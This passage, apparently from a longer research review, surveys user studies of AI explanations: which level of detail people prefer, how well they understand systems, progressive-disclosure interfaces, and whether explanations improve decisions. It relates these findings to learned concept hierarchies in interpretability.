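A coarse explanation can pass every swap and removal test and still not help the person reading it. Studies with people measure which explanation they prefer, how well they understand the system afterwards, and how well they do a task with it. These measures often give different results. People tend to prefer more detail than designers expect, and detail sometimes improves their understanding, but there is much less evidence that it improves their decisions. Most of these studies tested explanations of things like song recommendations, adverts and loans, so they apply to concept hierarchies only indirectly.

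### What people prefer

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between two explanations for an automated decision. The two differed in how specific their reasons were (such as "sports websites" or "basketballnews.com") and in how many they listed (three or six). In the first study, 216 people judged explanations for adverts and for refused loans.

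The researchers gave each property a preference score. In the usual model for such choices, a difference of d between two scores means that the average person picks the higher-scoring option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), if everything else is equal. For adverts, general reasons scored 0.174 and specific ones −0.174, so d is 0.348 and the probability is 59%. The other results convert in the same way:

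| Decision | General or specific reasons | Three or six reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | General, 59% | Six, 66% |
| Refused loan | Specific, 66% | Six, 72% |

A second study, with 960 people, covered only loans. People preferred specific reasons whether the bank approved or refused the loan, and whether it was for a laptop or a house, so neither bad news nor high stakes explains why preferences differed between loans and adverts. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people think in general terms early in a purchase, when they see an advert, and in specific terms once they have applied for a loan. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as that a list of the exact websites someone visited may feel intrusive. The respondents were also choosing on behalf of a fictional consumer.

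An explanation with six reasons is still short. An attribution graph can have 55 nodes after pruning, and these results don't show that anyone would want to read that many.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people summary or detailed descriptions of the data used to train an AI system. Here too, people preferred the detailed descriptions. They rated their own understanding and their trust in the system higher after reading them, even though the detailed descriptions took more mental effort.

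In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), however, the same researchers warn that the detailed descriptions may have made people overestimate what they knew. They tried to measure actual understanding by asking participants for the system's advantages and disadvantages, but participants drew different conclusions from the same information and could defend them. Participants also overlooked some parts of the detailed descriptions.

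### What people understand

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of simplifying an explanation. Leaving things out makes it less complete, while replacing the real procedure with a simpler one makes it less sound. In an attribution graph, pruning reduces completeness, and a supernode that creates a path the model doesn't have reduces soundness.

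The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of explanations for a working song recommender. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their collections, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Decision trees are branching sets of questions, in this case about properties such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees, while less sound ones showed a single tree or a single question that approximated all 100. The most complete explanation included all 15 listeners and an overview of the whole process, and less complete ones left some of this out.

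Seventeen people with no background in computer science each saw one of four combinations. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores, and mostly high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
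| High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best. They call the study qualitative, and with four or five people in each group, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. It does suggest how detail can overload people. Those who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others. The researchers suspect that the complicated trees drew attention away from the other explanations.

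A survey of user studies by Ma (2024), *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concludes instead that a moderate level of detail can help understanding. Ma cites Mishra and Rzeszotarski, who found that people understood a model's predictions better with a balance of coarse and fine explanations. The findings may be compatible, because Kulesza and colleagues' medium version described a procedure that the recommender didn't use, whereas an explanation can replace "apple" with "fruit" and remain true. Moderate detail may work well when the simplification omits information without adding anything false.

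People can read too much into even a complete explanation. Every participant in the song study had a full list of the information the recommender used, yet each of them at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each covers what the other leaves open. In a concept hierarchy, the explanation "fruit" could come with a note that the model's answer doesn't depend on which fruit it is, if tests have shown that.

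### Opening the details step by step

Instead of choosing one level for everyone, an interface can start with a short explanation and let people ask for more. Designers call this progressive disclosure. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, built a version in which the user questions an explanatory tree. Their example model learned when one living thing "tracks down" another, and it consists of two rules: a carnivore tracks down a herbivore, and a herbivore tracks down a plant. A conversation about Bobby the rabbit could go through these steps:

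1. The user asks what "tracks down" means and gets the general rules.
2. The user asks why Bobby tracks down a dandelion. The program answers that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant.
3. The user asks why Bobby is a herbivore. The program answers that Bobby is a rabbit, and rabbits are herbivores.
4. When the program reaches a basic fact, such as Bobby being a rabbit, it has no further reasons to give, but the user can ask for a picture.
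5. The user can go back up and ask about the dandelion instead.

Finzel and colleagues' program builds the tree from a logical proof of the model's answer, with each statement above the reasons for it. A short answer therefore can't be false if the details below it are true. The hierarchies recovered from SAEs lack this guarantee, since a parent can be inactive when its child is active. However, the program needs a model made of logical rules, and Finzel and colleagues had not yet tested it with users.

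In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested a drill-down interface with 18 people. The interface displays the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that works through a problem in text before answering. A second language model divides this text into up to four phases, divides those into smaller steps, and summarises each one. The user can open a phase, then a step, then the original text. Participants understood the reasoning more accurately with the interface than from the raw text, and found it took less effort.

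The benefit may come from the summaries more than from the choice of level. Only the new interface had summaries, and it improved, among other things, people's ability to summarise the model's strategy, which the summaries had already partly done for them. Anik and Bunt's experiment separates the two effects better because it presented the same descriptions with and without progressive disclosure, which lets people open sections on demand. Progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce mental effort or change how well people thought they understood, although they felt they had learned more.

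Detailed explanations are also useful only if people open them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns people about manipulative replies from chatbots. Participants in an early test found layered warnings easier to understand, but engaged with them less when opening them took more effort. In the final version, a label on the reply names only the broad type of pressure, and a more detailed scan highlights the relevant wording and explains the specific tactic. The first warning is compulsory, and later explanations are optional.

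Users of a drill-down interface therefore rely on the top level to decide where to look. In an early test of *ReTrace*, all four experts read the summaries first and opened only some of the details. Suppose they did the same with the earlier tree of contributions, where fruit has +0.2 and vegetable has +0.3. They might open the vegetable group, find that carrot and leek have small effects, and never see that apple has +0.8 and pear −0.6. Marking groups that contain large opposing effects would reduce this risk.

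An explanation that starts simple can also be designed to hide errors. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 100 people use two versions of a program that estimates mood from writing. One showed a single meter for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the estimate. Both used the same model, which was off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. People expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours distracted them and undermined their simple ideas of how the program worked.

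Springer and Whittaker suggest, based on this and a second study, starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors while people learn how a system works. This may suit app users, but someone checking a model for faults needs to see those errors.

### Whether people make better decisions

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested AI explanations in real professional work. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions in recordings of people sleeping. They worked without AI, with an AI that gave only suggestions, or with one that also explained them. The explanations included the AI's confidence and the signals that most influenced each suggestion. Some specialists used the AI from the start, and some used it afterwards to check what they had marked.

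When the specialists used the AI for checking, explanations improved their accuracy on individual disruptions by a median of about 30% compared with suggestions alone. The work took longer with explanations, and also when specialists used the AI for checking instead of from the start. Most specialists preferred having the AI from the start, although checking afterwards gave more accurate counts.

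This is good evidence that explanations can help experts with a difficult task. However, the group was small, and accuracy here means agreement with the clinical standard used to train the AI. The comparison was between explanations and no explanations, so it doesn't show which level of detail is best.

Other studies found that explanations didn't help, or did harm. Ma describes an experiment on predicting apartment prices in which seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they were shown too much information. In another experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's suggestions, whether or not the suggestions were right. Explanations that people like can therefore make them worse at noticing when a model is wrong, which is what interpretability researchers most want to use explanations for.

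### Experts and novices

The evidence doesn't support a simple rule of giving novices short explanations and experts long ones. In the song study, the people who did best had no technical background and received the fullest explanation.

Studies also disagree about who benefits most. Ma concludes that experts usually gain more than novices, and cites research by Szymanski and colleagues in which people new to AI gained less from explanations but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. Kraft and colleagues cite a medical study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most and experienced clinicians had no significant gain.

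The two results probably concern different kinds of expertise, one in AI and the other in the subject being explained. People who know little about AI may misread an explanation, so knowing more would make it easier to use. A senior doctor may already know what a medical explanation says, and so need it less than a junior doctor, who can follow it and still learn from it.

Different experts may also need different details. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations should match the reader's expertise. In their example, an engineer can easily read a ranked list of influential variables, while a doctor or road-safety manager wants to know what would happen if one of those variables changed. They base this argument on experience and earlier research and do not test it. If they are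 right, an engineer using a concept hierarchy might open "fruit" to see the features inside it, while a nutritionist might want to know whether the answer would change if the fruit were a pear.

### Finding faults with a learned hierarchy

Most of the user studies closest to learned concept hierarchies did not test whether people could find a model's faults. In the studies of sub-concept names and hierarchical bottlenecks, people judged names and rated explanations. In the study of extracted feature graphs, they rated how related two features were. The students who tested ACD had a more practical task, choosing the more accurate of two networks, but ACD groups words or pixels rather than learned concepts.

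People seem to want to use concepts to check models. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) presents a tool for browsing the concepts an image classifier uses. In its user study, several participants looked through examples to check whether the model "understood" a class, a use the designers hadn't planned for. This doesn't show how often such checks find real faults.

Researchers could test this directly by putting known faults into a model, then giving one group of people its learned hierarchy and another group the same features as a flat list. They could compare how many people in each group found each fault, how long they took, and how many nonexistent faults they reported. Some of the faults should be invisible at the top level, like the opposing effects of apple and pear, because people who start with a coarse explanation are most likely to miss these.
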